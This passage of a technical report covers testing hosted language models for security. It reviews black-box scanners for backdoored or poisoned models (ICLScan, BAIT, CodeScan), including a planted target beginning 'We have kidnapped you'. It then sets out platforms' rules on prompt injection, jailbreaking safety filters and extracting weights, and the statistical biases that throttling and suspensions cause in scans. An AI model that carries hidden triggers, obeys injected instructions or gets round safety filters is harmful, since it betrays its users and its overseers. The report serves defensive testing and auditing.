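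*ICLScan* plants a second, harmless backdoor in the prompt. The tester writes worked examples, a few of which pair an invented trigger with the suspected behaviour. A clean model follows most of the examples, while a backdoored one tends to adopt the new trigger. Hasan and Hossain cite precision and recall near 100% with 10 to 20 queries, but the tester has to know the type of behaviour in advance.

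*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the target instead of the trigger. It adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of about 20 harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way each time. One planted target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so always choosing the more likely word would have led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. When the choice is unclear, BAIT also compares the words that could come next. The most likely word after "We have" was "kidnapped", at 0.99, while the most likely after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, so BAIT chose "have". It flags a model if the words after the first have an average probability above 0.9.

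With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 prompts, BAIT's first step takes two million requests. At 1,000 requests a minute, that is about 33 hours, plus the time to extend the promising candidates. BAIT can do this only because it assumes that the backdoor always produces the same target, and it also needs token probabilities.

Shen and colleagues also planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT recovered two of the three targets exactly and a garbled version of the third. The test included no clean OpenAI models, so it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate.

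*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a tool for scanning models that write code. CodeScan compares the structure of programs instead of their exact words, because the same insecure program can appear with different variable names. It also tries each token in a vocabulary, then uses a language model to check recurring structures for vulnerabilities. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the first token of the target, it recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned code models.

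| Method | What the endpoint must return | What the tester must know or assume | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-feeding (Hasan and Hossain) | Text | How to recognise malicious output | 5 of 6 models; 92% of flagged conversations correct |
| *ICLScan* | Text | The type of target | Precision and recall near 100% |
| BAIT (Shen and colleagues) | Token probabilities | The target is always the same | ROC-AUC of 0.98 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) |
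| CodeScan (Yan and colleagues) | Text | The class of vulnerability, with suitable prompts | Over 97% accuracy on 117 models |

The published detection rates come from each method's own developers. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their fixed-sentence models, it detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of the models based on Qwen 1.5B. ICLScan detected 33%, 42% and none, even though they gave it the exact target. They were comparing these methods with their own scanner, but the gap from the published rates is large enough that a customer shouldn't rely on those rates for a new model. A clean result from any of the four methods excludes only backdoors that meet the method's assumptions, and only as reliably as the method detects them in that kind of model.

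### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes one side in a dispute over whether auditors need more than query access to a model. Backdoors illustrate the dispute well, because queries can't establish that a model has no hidden triggers, while access to the weights at least allows a better search for them.

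Sending queries is a good way to test for jailbreaks and prompt injection, because most attackers have only that access too. It can't rule out a backdoor, because the attacker knows the trigger and the auditor doesn't.

Black-box tests also examine the system that people use, including its system prompt and filters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly argues that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who studied only the weights could report a backdoor whose output the platform's filter always blocks, or miss one in the server code. But the paper also calls black-box access "minimally necessary" and discusses when auditors need more, so it contradicts Casper and colleagues less directly than their title suggests.

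The remaining objection to handing over weights is that they are valuable trade secrets, and a company can't take back a leaked copy. A company can still give an auditor more than text without sharing the files. Log-probabilities are enough for BAIT, although companies have restricted them to protect the weights. *ConfGuard* (2025) needs only the probability of the most likely token, and *Probe before You Talk* needs no internal access. Both look for signs of a trigger while the model is in use, so the customer doesn't have to find the trigger beforehand.

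Fine-tuning access could reveal more. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. An auditor could try this on a private copy of the model that stays on the platform's servers, if the platform's fine-tuning service supports that kind of training.

Under supervised inspection, the company runs the auditor's scanner on its own machines and releases only the results. This would allow a test like Microsoft's without sharing the weights. The auditor still has to know that the tested files are the ones the endpoint serves, which hardware attestation could show. Finding a backdoor in the surrounding server code would require a separate review.

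The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to request more than query access to a model. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance with the Act when the company's documents don't settle it. It can appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to include the model's weights, though the article doesn't mention them. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

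Article 92 gives customers no such right. The supplier of machine parts could instead ask a platform that holds the model files to run a backdoor scanner and report the hash of the files it scanned.

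## Permission to test: the rules of AWS, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face

Paying for a hosted model does not necessarily give a customer permission to attack it. The customer's contract with the platform sets the main rules, and the company that made the model often adds its own. A consultant who tests someone else's application also needs the owner's permission. Some of the tests in the earlier sections are allowed on one platform and forbidden on another.

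### Microsoft

Microsoft has the clearest rules. Its Rules of Engagement for security testing cover its online services, including AI, but not LinkedIn, GitHub or Activision Blizzard, which have their own processes for reporting vulnerabilities. Microsoft encourages testers to try to break out of "AI system boundaries", for example by bypassing restrictions in a system prompt. Testers must do this in their own tenant (an organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud) or with the owner's explicit authorisation. The supplier of machine parts could therefore put its assistant on Azure, send it the 40 hostile delivery notes and try to extract the canary.

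The supplier wouldn't need Microsoft's prior approval, because Microsoft stopped requiring it for penetration tests (simulated attacks on a system) of Azure resources in June 2017. If the supplier hires a consultant, the consultant needs the supplier's written authorisation, which Microsoft won't give on the supplier's behalf. Microsoft's rules also apply to anyone who tests other systems from Azure, so a tester who runs garak on an Azure server against a Bedrock model has to follow Microsoft's rules as well as AWS's.

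The same Rules of Engagement prohibit extracting training data, model architectures or model weights. Nasr and colleagues' method of recovering memorised text would break this rule, as would measuring a model's hidden width, which is part of its architecture. It is less clear whether the rule prohibits a supplier from planting canaries in its own fine-tuning data and then extracting them. Microsoft lists extraction as an example of accessing data without permission, and the supplier would only be recovering codes that it wrote itself. But the rule makes no exception for a customer's own training data.

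Microsoft also prohibits automated testing that generates "excessive traffic", but does not give a numerical limit. In the same rules, it encourages customers to simulate heavy loads on their own applications. Staying within the account's quota is sensible, but Microsoft does not promise that traffic within the quota will be considered acceptable.

Microsoft also requires testers who find a vulnerability in its services to report it immediately and not use it beyond an initial proof of concept. This could affect how they measure attack success rates. The rule shouldn't matter if the weakness is in the supplier's own system prompt. But if a prompt gets past Microsoft's platform filter, sending it another 298 times to estimate how often it works might count as exploiting the vulnerability. The rules do not define "vulnerability", so the tester should ask Microsoft before continuing.

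Microsoft encourages testers to create test accounts or trial tenants to look for leaks between customers, which is how the two-account cache test works. It prohibits any interaction with other people's data without permission, so sending a guess at a law firm's confidential template to see whether it is cached would probably break that rule. Testers also may not use credentials that aren't theirs, even ones that have leaked publicly, so they can't check a memorised access key by trying it.

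### AWS

AWS has several policies that could apply to hostile prompts, and they are not fully consistent. AWS's *Penetration Testing* allows customers to run penetration tests on "certain services", so a service that isn't on AWS's list may be off limits. One example, given in AWS's *Load and penetration testing*, is Amazon Connect, a call-centre service that is not on the list and does not support customer penetration tests.

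*Penetration testing for Amazon API Gateway and AWS Lambda functions*, an answer on AWS's support forum, re:Post, had reproduced the list by May 2024. The list included virtual servers, databases and several other services, but not Bedrock, though AWS may have changed it since. Permission to attack a virtual server covers a machine in the customer's own account, whereas a Bedrock model is part of a service that AWS operates. AWS guidance that re:Post had quoted by June 2024 did not permit customers to assess the AWS services themselves.

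The AWS Service Terms give testers a better basis for scanning. The version of 11 May 2026 lets customers run benchmarks, comparative tests and evaluations of AWS services. Anyone who discloses the results must include all the information needed to replicate them, and must accept that AWS may benchmark their products in return. For a scan of a Bedrock model, that information would presumably include the prompts, the model version, the temperature, the system prompt and the detector. A scorecard that lists its probes only by identification code, as 0DIN's does, would not be enough.

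This permission has limits, because the Service Terms also require customers to follow the Responsible AI Policy, last updated in January 2025. In that policy, AWS forbids customers to "intentionally circumvent safety filters and functionality" or to prompt models to violate its policies. The ban covers third-party models and has no exception for testing. Yet the policy also requires customers to test their systems if they use AI for decisions about matters such as health, jobs or credit.

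The delivery-note test is fairly easy to defend under this policy. The hidden sentence is only an instruction to print a harmless marker, and printing it violates no AWS policy. A probe designed to make the model produce malware does exactly what the policy prohibits. A customer who tries to defeat their own Bedrock guardrail falls somewhere in between. They are intentionally circumventing a safety filter, but they set it up themselves and need to know whether it works.

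AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, as it stood in September 2026, may protect some of this work. AWS treats good-faith security research as authorised and promises not to take legal action over it, even if the researcher bypasses technical protections. The researcher must:

- use only their own accounts, or others with written permission;
- go no further than necessary to demonstrate the problem;
- report it within 72 hours;
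- give AWS a reasonable time to fix it before publishing.

AWS adds that this policy prevails over any conflicting terms. A researcher could argue that it therefore overrides the ban on circumventing filters. But AWS also requires researchers to follow their other agreements with the company, and the promise covers research into security flaws. AWS might not regard a harmful answer from another company's model as a flaw in its own service. AWS strongly encourages researchers to send their planned method to its security team beforehand, and a written reply would protect them much better than their own reading of the policies.

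Publishing a successful attack on a Bedrock model can also create a conflict. The benchmark clause requires the researcher to disclose enough to replicate the attack, but under the vulnerability policy, AWS asks the researcher not to share the details until it has fixed the problem. The simplest way to satisfy both is to wait for the fix before publishing anything.

Two other clauses in the Service Terms affect tests from earlier sections. AWS forbids customers from even trying to extract model weights or reproduce the training data of its AI services, so a test that recovers nothing still breaks the rule. As with Microsoft, it is unclear whether this includes a customer's own fine-tuning data. AWS also forbids customers from generating content "for the express purpose of training an AI model" unless the service permits it. Read literally, this could rule out IRIS, the identity test that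 trains a classifier on a model's replies. The clause isn't limited to competing products, though AWS probably had those in mind.

The terms change often. ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms*, a third-party tracker, had captured 26 versions by October 2026, the latest dated 13 October. A change on 2 June concerned abuse detection on Bedrock and how long AWS keeps content. The tracker's summaries of later changes don't mention the ban on extraction, but they are short, so a tester should read the current terms and record their date with the scan.

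### Google

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified in December 2024, prohibits generating content that helps anyone circumvent abuse protections or safety filters. Its example is manipulating a model to contravene Google's policies, which fairly describes a jailbreak test. The policy separately prohibits generating malware and phishing messages, so some of garak's probes would violate both prohibitions if they succeeded.

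Google says it "may" make exceptions to the policy on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. The policy does not explain how to apply or who decides, so a researcher can't treat the possibility of an exception as permission. At best, the researcher could cite these grounds if Google objects. A customer who only wants to test an assistant with harmless markers has less to worry about, for the same reason as on AWS.

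Google adds further conditions for models it labels "Advanced AI". As of November 2026, these were all versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Before anyone can enable one of these models in a project, someone with authority to bind the organisation must accept an addendum to the contract. Administrators can prevent staff from accepting it by withholding a particular permission.

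Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, dated 27 May 2026, lets the company store prompts and replies outside the customer's account for up to 60 days. During that time, automated tools can review them, as can authorised staff where necessary. Google Cloud's November documentation gives a period of 30 days, which is within the addendum's maximum. If the addendum conflicts with the rest of the contract, the addendum prevails. It gives Google more ways to detect violations of the Prohibited Use Policy, which still applies, and adds no permission for security testing.

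### Hugging Face and its partners

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) are much less specific. Their sections on using the services, accounts and termination contain no rule about security testing. Hugging Face requires customers to obey the law and its other policies, and reserves the right to suspend anyone at any time, with or without cause or notice. Customers also agree to cover its costs if someone brings a claim over how they used the service, so a scan could be expensive for the tester even if Hugging Face had not objected to it.

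These terms do not seem to have changed after intruders broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, or after Nvidia confirmed in September that it would buy the company. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service* recorded no change between 6 May and 21 October 2026, and the document still had its original date of 15 September 2022. But the tracker compares only this document, and Hugging Face can set extra terms for individual services, which could have changed separately.

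The terms describe the dedicated Inference Endpoints but not the Inference Providers router. For the router, Hugging Face refers customers to each partner's own data policies. A tester should also read each partner's acceptable use rules, because the partner runs the model and may have its own ban on hostile prompts. Automatic routing makes this difficult, because if the router switches partners during a scan, the remaining prompts go to a company whose rules the tester may not have read. Naming the provider in the request avoids this problem as well as the technical one.

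The customer who set up a dedicated endpoint can authorise a test of the application, subject to Hugging Face's terms and the model's licence. Leaving a public endpoint open does not mean its owner has agreed to a security scan.

### Terms from the model's maker

Customers who rent a model through a cloud platform are usually still bound by the model maker's terms. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells its Claude models on Bedrock, and customers agree to Anthropic's commercial terms. The August 2025 version of those terms incorporates Anthropic's Usage Policy, forbids customers to reverse engineer or duplicate the service, and requires them to answer reasonable requests for information, including about their identity. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, and for several of them the additional terms are the model's published licence.

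AWS states that its promise not to sue does not bind third parties, so a researcher with AWS's approval to test Claude on Bedrock could still break Anthropic's terms. To be safe, the researcher needs permission from both companies. Anthropic's terms also apply on Google Cloud, where a separate section of them covers the models that Google calls Advanced AI.

The choice of platform affects who receives the prompts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as it stood in November 2026, states that AWS retains prompts and replies from Claude Fable 5 but does not share them with Anthropic. Google Cloud customers must agree to share this data with Anthropic to use Fable 5. AWS also sells a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic processes the content outside AWS. A tester who doesn't want Anthropic to see unpublished probes would therefore choose Bedrock, although AWS may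 still tell Anthropic about the customer's usage, without the content.

Platforms can write special rules for OpenAI's models too. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required customers to test their applications thoroughly for undesirable behaviour and prohibited harmful content in both prompts and replies. Taken literally, these rules made it hard to test whether a model refused hateful requests, because the test prompts could themselves contain prohibited content. The current Rules of Engagement make Microsoft's support for such tests clearer, but customers are still bound by the terms under which they bought the service.

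Some companies give approved customers special access for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is available through Google Cloud for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 and later versions of each. The Advanced AI addendum applies to these models only when a customer enables them for the programme, and Google then logs every prompt and reply. Google's own model for cybersecurity work, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), has separate logging rules.

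Verification can help a defender whose legitimate requests would otherwise be refused, a common problem in Campbell's study of student security teams. It may also change what a scan measures: if the verified version of a model has looser safeguards, its refusal rate is a poor guide to the version that other customers use. A tester with verified access should run refusal tests from an ordinary project and report which kind of access was used for each result.

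### What platforms record

The table shows what AWS, Google and Hugging Face keep, according to their 2026 documentation.

| Service | What the platform stores | Maximum period | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: OpenAI's closed models | Traffic that a classifier flags | 30 days | None described |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and replies | 30 days | AWS may review flagged traffic |
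| Google Cloud: most models | Prompts, if classifiers detect suspicious activity | 90 days | Google staff may review flagged prompts |
| Google Cloud: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and replies, in the customer's own environment | 30 days | Flagged prompts, for customers on the standard online terms |
| Google Cloud: other companies' Advanced AI | All prompts and replies | 30 days in the documentation, 60 in the addendum | Google staff may review flagged prompts |
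| Hugging Face: Inference Providers | Debugging logs without prompts or replies | 30 days | None described; the partner's policies also apply |
| Hugging Face: Inference Endpoints | Logs without the content of requests | 30 days | None described |

Some customers can avoid part of this. By default, Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from ordinary prompt logging, but an exemption for Advanced AI models on Google Cloud also depends on the model's maker. Eligible customers can ask AWS not to retain any of their traffic to OpenAI models, and those in the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme have the same arrangement for Fable until 31 December 2026.

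A security scan is likely to trigger these systems because its prompts resemble an attacker's, so testers should assume that someone at the platform may read them. Invented delivery notes and random canaries are harmless in a log, but copies of real customer emails could stay there for months. A company that needs to use real documents should check where the platform stores them. If a Bedrock customer has enabled routing between regions, AWS keeps the retained text in the region that processed the request.

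AWS analyses retained traffic after the model has replied, so a scan can finish without errors and still lead to a complaint later. AWS emails its questions to the address on the account and may suspend a customer who doesn't respond. If the scan ran from an old test account whose mailbox nobody reads, the supplier could miss the warning. Google may also contact a customer about flagged prompts before it suspends access.

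If Bedrock's classifier detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, Bedrock may return HTTP status 400 with a `ValidationException`, which a scanner can also mistake for a formatting error. A scanner for image models should log the full message and stop so that a person can investigate, because AWS may report the incident to the authorities.

### How a suspension distorts a scan

Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that there is an attack on its service or a breach of its restrictions, and it says it will make reasonable efforts to give written notice. Google acts against customers who fail to address flagged behaviour or whose abuse is severe or repeated, and it may cut off all their Google Cloud services, not just the model. Microsoft may interrupt even a valid test at any time. It advises customers who receive an abuse notice to reply with their authorisation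 and a description of the test, so testers should have both ready before they start.

A suspension halfway through a scan can make the model look safer than it is. Suppose a scan has 1,000 prompts, of which 600 are mild and 400 severe. The model fails on 5% of the mild prompts and 30% of the severe ones, so the full scan would find:

(600 × 5% + 400 × 30%) / 1,000 = 150 / 1,000 = 15%

The scanner sends the mild prompts first. The platform suspends the account after 700 prompts, when the scanner has sent only 100 of the severe ones. The measured rate is then:

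(600 × 5% + 100 × 30%) / 700 = 60 / 700 ≈ 8.6%

If the script keeps sending prompts and records the 300 error messages as refusals, the rate drops to 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Sending the prompts in random order removes most of this bias, because the first 700 would contain about the same mix as the whole set.

Random order doesn't help with a different bias, which arises if the model's failures themselves cause the suspension. Suppose a platform suspends an account as soon as it detects a third harmful reply, and this happens on the 21st request. The raw failure rate is 3/21, or 14.3%. But the scan was certain to end on a failure, which makes the rate too high on average. If *k* is the number of failures that triggers the suspension and *n* is the number of requests sent by then, the standard correction is:

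estimated rate = (k − 1) / (n − 1) = 2 / 20 = 10%

This formula assumes that the requests are independent and equally likely to fail, and that the platform always suspends access after the same number of failures. Testers rarely know a platform's threshold, and offline analysis would delay the suspension anyway. They should therefore report how many prompts they planned to send, how many received a reply and what happened just before access ended.

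Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. AWS may suspend access to a single model. If two models behave identically but the tester loses access to one after the mild prompts, that one will appear safer. The tester should compare the models only on prompts that both received.

If the supplier scans its assistant from the account that runs the live version, a suspension could also leave its customers without the service. A separate test account reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because platforms may act against the whole organisation.

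### Safe harbours and bug bounties

Platforms have good reasons for these restrictions. They can't tell from a request for malware whether it came from a researcher or a criminal, and criminals could easily abuse a promise to tolerate anyone who claims to be doing research. Heavy traffic can also slow the service for other customers. Microsoft says its rules are meant to protect its infrastructure and customer data, and AWS asks researchers to delay publication so that it can protect customers first.

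The restrictions also discourage useful research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) argues that AI companies' terms and enforcement make some researchers afraid of losing their accounts or facing legal action. It proposes that companies commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect them from account suspensions.

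Their evidence comes largely from their own experience of testing AI systems, so it can't show how many projects researchers have abandoned. Some suspensions are documented, however. Marcus and Southen (2024) reported in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that the image service Midjourney banned Southen after he published examples of output that closely resembled copyrighted films. Midjourney is a consumer service, not one of the four platforms here, and a single ban doesn't establish how often this happens. Deterrence is hard to measure because a researcher who drops the riskiest prompts from a study, or never starts it, leaves no record.

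Longpre and colleagues also consider researcher access programmes a poor substitute for these protections. The company chooses who gets access and may leave out its critics. The same objection applies to verified access for cybersecurity work, although verification does help platforms tell researchers from criminals. Letting an independent body vet researchers would address both concerns better than leaving the choice to the company whose model they want to test.

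By late 2026, AWS and Microsoft offered something close to the legal half of the proposal. AWS promises not to sue, and says it will make known that the research was in good faith if someone else takes legal action. It excludes denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service, and keeps its right to act against research that targets other customers. Microsoft has a Bounty Legal Safe Harbor for people who test in good faith.

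Neither AWS nor Microsoft guarantees that a researcher's account will stay open. AWS lists account suspension among its responses to research that is not in good faith. This implies that good-faith researchers won't be suspended, but AWS decides who qualifies. Microsoft can interrupt even valid tests, which is harder still to reconcile with a technical safe harbour. Someone running a scan of several thousand prompts is also more likely to have their account suspended than to be sued.

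Microsoft pays for reports of many types of vulnerability if they fall within the published scope of one of its bounty programmes. AWS takes reports through a disclosure programme on HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for companies, and promises to reply within 24 hours. The AWS reporting page doesn't mention payment. Independent programmes such as 0DIN also pay for flaws in AI models, but a reward from 0DIN doesn't mean that the platform or the model's maker has given the researcher permission to test.

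### The rules by activity

"Unclear" in this table means the listed document does not plainly allow or forbid the activity. A model maker's terms may add restrictions in any row.

| Activity | Platform | Status | Document and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the system prompt of one's own application | Microsoft | Allowed | Microsoft, Rules of Engagement, July 2026 |
| Prompt injection with a harmless marker | AWS | Unclear, but easy to defend | AWS, Responsible AI Policy, January 2025 |
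| Prompt injection with a harmless marker | Google | Unclear, but easy to defend | Google, Prohibited Use Policy, December 2024 |
| Jailbreaks meant to defeat safety filters | Microsoft | Allowed in one's own tenant | Microsoft, Rules of Engagement, July 2026 |
| Jailbreaks meant to defeat safety filters | AWS | Forbidden; the safe harbour might protect good-faith research | AWS, Responsible AI Policy, January 2025; AWS, Vulnerability Reporting, September 2026 |
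| Jailbreaks meant to defeat safety filters | Google | Forbidden unless Google makes an exception | Google, Prohibited Use Policy, December 2024 |
| Any hostile prompts | Hugging Face | Unclear; the routed partner's rules also apply | Hugging Face, Terms of Service, September 2022 |
| Benchmarks and comparisons | AWS | Allowed, if anything published can be replicated | AWS, Service Terms, May 2026 |
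| Extracting weights or the original training data | Microsoft | Forbidden | Microsoft, Rules of Engagement, July 2026 |
| Extracting weights or the original training data | AWS | Forbidden, even as an attempt | AWS, Service Terms, May 2026 |
| Recovering canaries from one's own fine-tuning data | Microsoft | Unclear | Microsoft, Rules of Engagement, July 2026 |
| Recovering canaries from one's own fine-tuning data | AWS | Unclear | AWS, Service Terms, May 2026 |
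| Reverse engineering Claude | AWS | Forbidden by Anthropic | AWS, Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, August 2025 |
| Training a model-identity classifier on replies | AWS | Unclear; forbidden on a literal reading | AWS, Service Terms, May 2026 |
| Cache tests between two of one's own accounts | Microsoft | Allowed | Microsoft, Rules of Engagement, July 2026 |
| Automated tests with excessive traffic | Microsoft | Forbidden, with no figure given | Microsoft, Rules of Engagement, July 2026 |
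| Denial-of-service tests | AWS | Outside the safe harbour | AWS, Vulnerability Reporting, September 2026 |
| Any use of an Advanced AI model | Google | Allowed only after accepting extra logging and review | Google, Advanced AI Safety Addendum, May 2026 |

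## Rate limits: how many queries a scan can send

Even a permitted scan must stay within its quota, which is the number of requests or tokens that a platform allows an account in a given time. Larsen's refusal test sends 876 prompts 20 times each, so it needs 17,520 requests. That takes 4 hours 52 minutes at 60 requests a minute, but about 18 days at 1,000 requests a day, and the platform could update the model in that time.

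### What the limits count

A limit on requests per minute counts each call the same, however short it is, while a limit on tokens per minute counts the amount of text, so prompts with long documents use it up faster. Platforms may also set daily limits or restrict how many requests can be in progress at once. Several limits usually apply together, and the tightest one determines how long the scan takes.

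Microsoft limits many of the models it sells directly to 400,000 tokens a minute, 1,000 requests a minute and 300 simultaneous requests. With 300 requests in progress, a tester can reach 1,000 a minute only if replies take an average of 18 seconds or less. A reasoning model, which generates intermediate steps before its answer, may take longer.

Platforms also count tokens differently. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*, Bedrock's main endpoint counts input and output against one quota and converts output tokens at a rate that depends on the model. The amount deducted also depends on the maximum reply length the tester sets, so a high maximum can slow a scan even if the replies are short. On Anthropic's own service, only tokens the model generates count towards the output limit, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*.

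### Quotas for Claude Haiku 4.5

Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in 0DIN's scorecard, is available on all three large cloud platforms. Its published quotas differ enormously:

| Platform | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute | Error at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, default | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | `ThrottlingException` |
| Microsoft Foundry, pay-as-you-go | 80 | 80,000 | HTTP status 429 |
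| Google Cloud | Varies by account | Varies by account | HTTP status 429, `RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED` |

The Bedrock request limit comes from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* and applies to requests that AWS may route between regions. The Foundry figures come from Microsoft's guide to Claude models, which was still a preview in June 2026. The same guide gives pay-as-you-go customers a default quota of zero for Claude Fable 5, so they can't scan that model without a quota increase.

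Google Cloud's *Quotas for Anthropic Claude models* gives no rate limit for Haiku 4.5 and directs customers to their own console. Google has published limits for other models, including 650 queries a minute for the open model in *OpenAI gpt-oss 120B* (2025), but it later listed only that model's maximum reply and context lengths. For Claude models launched after 26 May 2026, all versions in a family share one quota on Google's global endpoint. A scan that compares two such versions of Claude Opus therefore gets no more requests than a scan of one.

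An account's quota may be lower than the published default. Ziva, which runs a small online software service on Bedrock, reported in May 2026 that its account could send Haiku 4.5 only 10 requests a minute, a thousandth of the default. In *Anthropic Claude quota stuck at 0*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer with a paid account reported getting the 429 error on a test call to the same model. Two complaints don't show how common the problem is, but a tester should check the account's quota before planning a scan. Bedrock's quota dashboard shows only the configured limits, and AWS directs customers to CloudWatch, a separate monitoring service, for their current usage.

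In 2024, Hugging Face's free Inference API allowed signed-up users 1,000 requests a day and paying users 20,000, according to Hugging Face's *Rate Limits*. The current router, Inference Providers, limits use mainly by spending. Free users get $0.10 of credit a month and PRO subscribers get $2.00. After that, users pay the rates of the partner that runs the model, with no markup, though free users must buy more credit first. An organisation's administrators can set a spending limit, which could end a scan early, and the partner may also have its own rate limits.

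On a dedicated Inference Endpoint, the practical limit is how fast the customer's server can process requests. A larger server or a second copy of the model would shorten the scan but raise the bill.

### Calculating the budget

The number of calls is:

calls = prompts × repetitions × turns + judge calls

The time depends on whichever quota takes longest to satisfy:

time = the larger of (calls / requests per minute) and (tokens / tokens per minute)

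On Foundry, Haiku 4.5 has a request quota and a token quota, which together allow an average of 1,000 tokens per request at the full request rate. If calls use fewer tokens than that, the request quota limits the scan's speed, and if they use more, the token quota does. A daily quota or a limit on simultaneous requests can also limit the speed.

Suppose each of the 17,520 calls has 200 input tokens and 300 output tokens. LLM Reference, a site that collects model prices, listed Haiku 4.5 on Foundry in October 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The input then costs $3.50 and the output $26.28. The table compares this scan with two larger ones, leaving out the judge:

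| Scan | Calls | Time at 80 requests a minute | Time at 80,000 tokens a minute | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 17,520 | 3 h 39 min | 1 h 50 min | $29.78 |
| The same prompts, each with a 2,000-token document | 17,520 | 3 h 39 min | 9 h 8 min | $64.82 |
| Conversations of five turns | 87,600 | 18 h 15 min | 27 h 23 min | $236.52 |

The conversations require five times as many calls as the short prompts but cost nearly eight times as much, because the scanner resends the whole conversation at every turn. Five separate prompts would use 1,000 input tokens, while one five-turn conversation uses 6,000.

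A judge model adds one call per reply. Judging the short scan with Haiku 4.5 costs another $15.77 if each call contains the request, the reply and 300 tokens of instructions, and returns a 20-token verdict. If the judge shares the tested model's quota, the scan makes 35,040 calls and takes 7 hours 18 minutes. Using a judge with its own quota avoids this delay.

The short scan would take under two minutes at Bedrock's default request quota, but more than 29 hours at the 10 requests a minute that Ziva reported. For a single-turn scan of this size, waiting is therefore often a bigger problem than the price.

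### How throttling distorts the results

When a tester exceeds a quota, the platform throttles the account by rejecting or delaying further requests. As with a suspension, a script that records these rejections as refusals makes the model look safer than it is. It can also make a consistent model look erratic. Suppose a model would comply with a prompt all 20 times it is sent, but the platform rejects 5% of requests at random. There is a 64% chance that the script records at least one refusal, which counts the prompt towards the flip rate.

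A scanner can avoid this mistake by distinguishing between status codes. On Foundry, a throttled request returns status 429, while a blocked prompt returns 400. For Claude Fable 5, Microsoft returns status 200 with the stop reason `refusal` when a classifier refuses a request. Of these, only status 429 is a reason to resend the request.

If the scanner also resends refused or blocked requests, the model has more chances to fail. A model that complies 10% of the time would comply at least once in four tries 34% of the time, so allowing three retries would more than triple the apparent attack success rate.

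Giving up on throttled prompts too early can also skew the measured failure rate. A request with a long document needs more of the remaining token allowance than a short one, so the platform may reject it more often. Suppose a scan has 400 short prompts, on which the model fails 5% of the time, and 400 long ones, on which it fails 25% of the time. The full scan would measure a failure rate of 15%, but if the scanner abandons half of the long prompts, the measured rate falls to 70 in 600, or 11.7%. The scanner should put throttled prompts back in the queue and report any that never received a reply.

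Avoiding throttling is better still. Microsoft advises customers to increase traffic gradually and, after a 429 error, to wait for the time given in the `Retry-After` header. A scanner that sends 70 requests a minute under a limit of 80 would finish the short scan in 4 hours 10 minutes, only half an hour later than at full speed. Microsoft also warns that response times may vary more for customers with high sustained usage, which would make the cache-timing test less sensitive.

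The model may also change during a long scan. Sending the whole list 20 times in random order spreads the effect of the change across all prompts. But if the old version always refused a prompt and the new one always answers it, that prompt may get ten refusals and ten answers, and look highly unstable even though each version was consistent. The tester should therefore record the time of every reply and compare the early passes with the late ones.

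Repeating a small, fixed set of control prompts throughout a scan makes it easier to notice a change in the endpoint's behavior. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, 30 control requests a day would use 3% of the quota and provide 120 replies every four days. That is roughly enough to detect a refusal rate that doubles from 15% to 30%, but smaller changes would probably go unnoticed.

The tester should also decide in advance when to stop, for example after 17,520 valid replies or 24 hours, whichever comes first. Stopping when the results look interesting produces false alarms. A tester who compares two identical models after each fifth of a scan, and stops at the first difference significant at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm.

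### Ways to send more requests

A quota increase changes the results least, because the queries still go to the same endpoint, with the same model and filters. But AWS and Microsoft both prioritize customers who use their existing quota, and may deny increases to others. On Google Cloud, one customer's request for an increase failed with the reason `NOT_ENOUGH_USAGE_HISTORY`, according to *Anthropic Claude quotas stuck at 0*. A separate test account protects the live application from suspension but has little usage history, so security testers should open the account and apply for the increase well before the scan.

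On Azure, a customer can often add capacity by deploying a model in several regions, because Microsoft gives each region its own quota, although it has begun to pool quotas across regions for some models. The tester has to use the same model version and filter settings in every region. Microsoft's ban on excessive traffic still applies, even with more quota.

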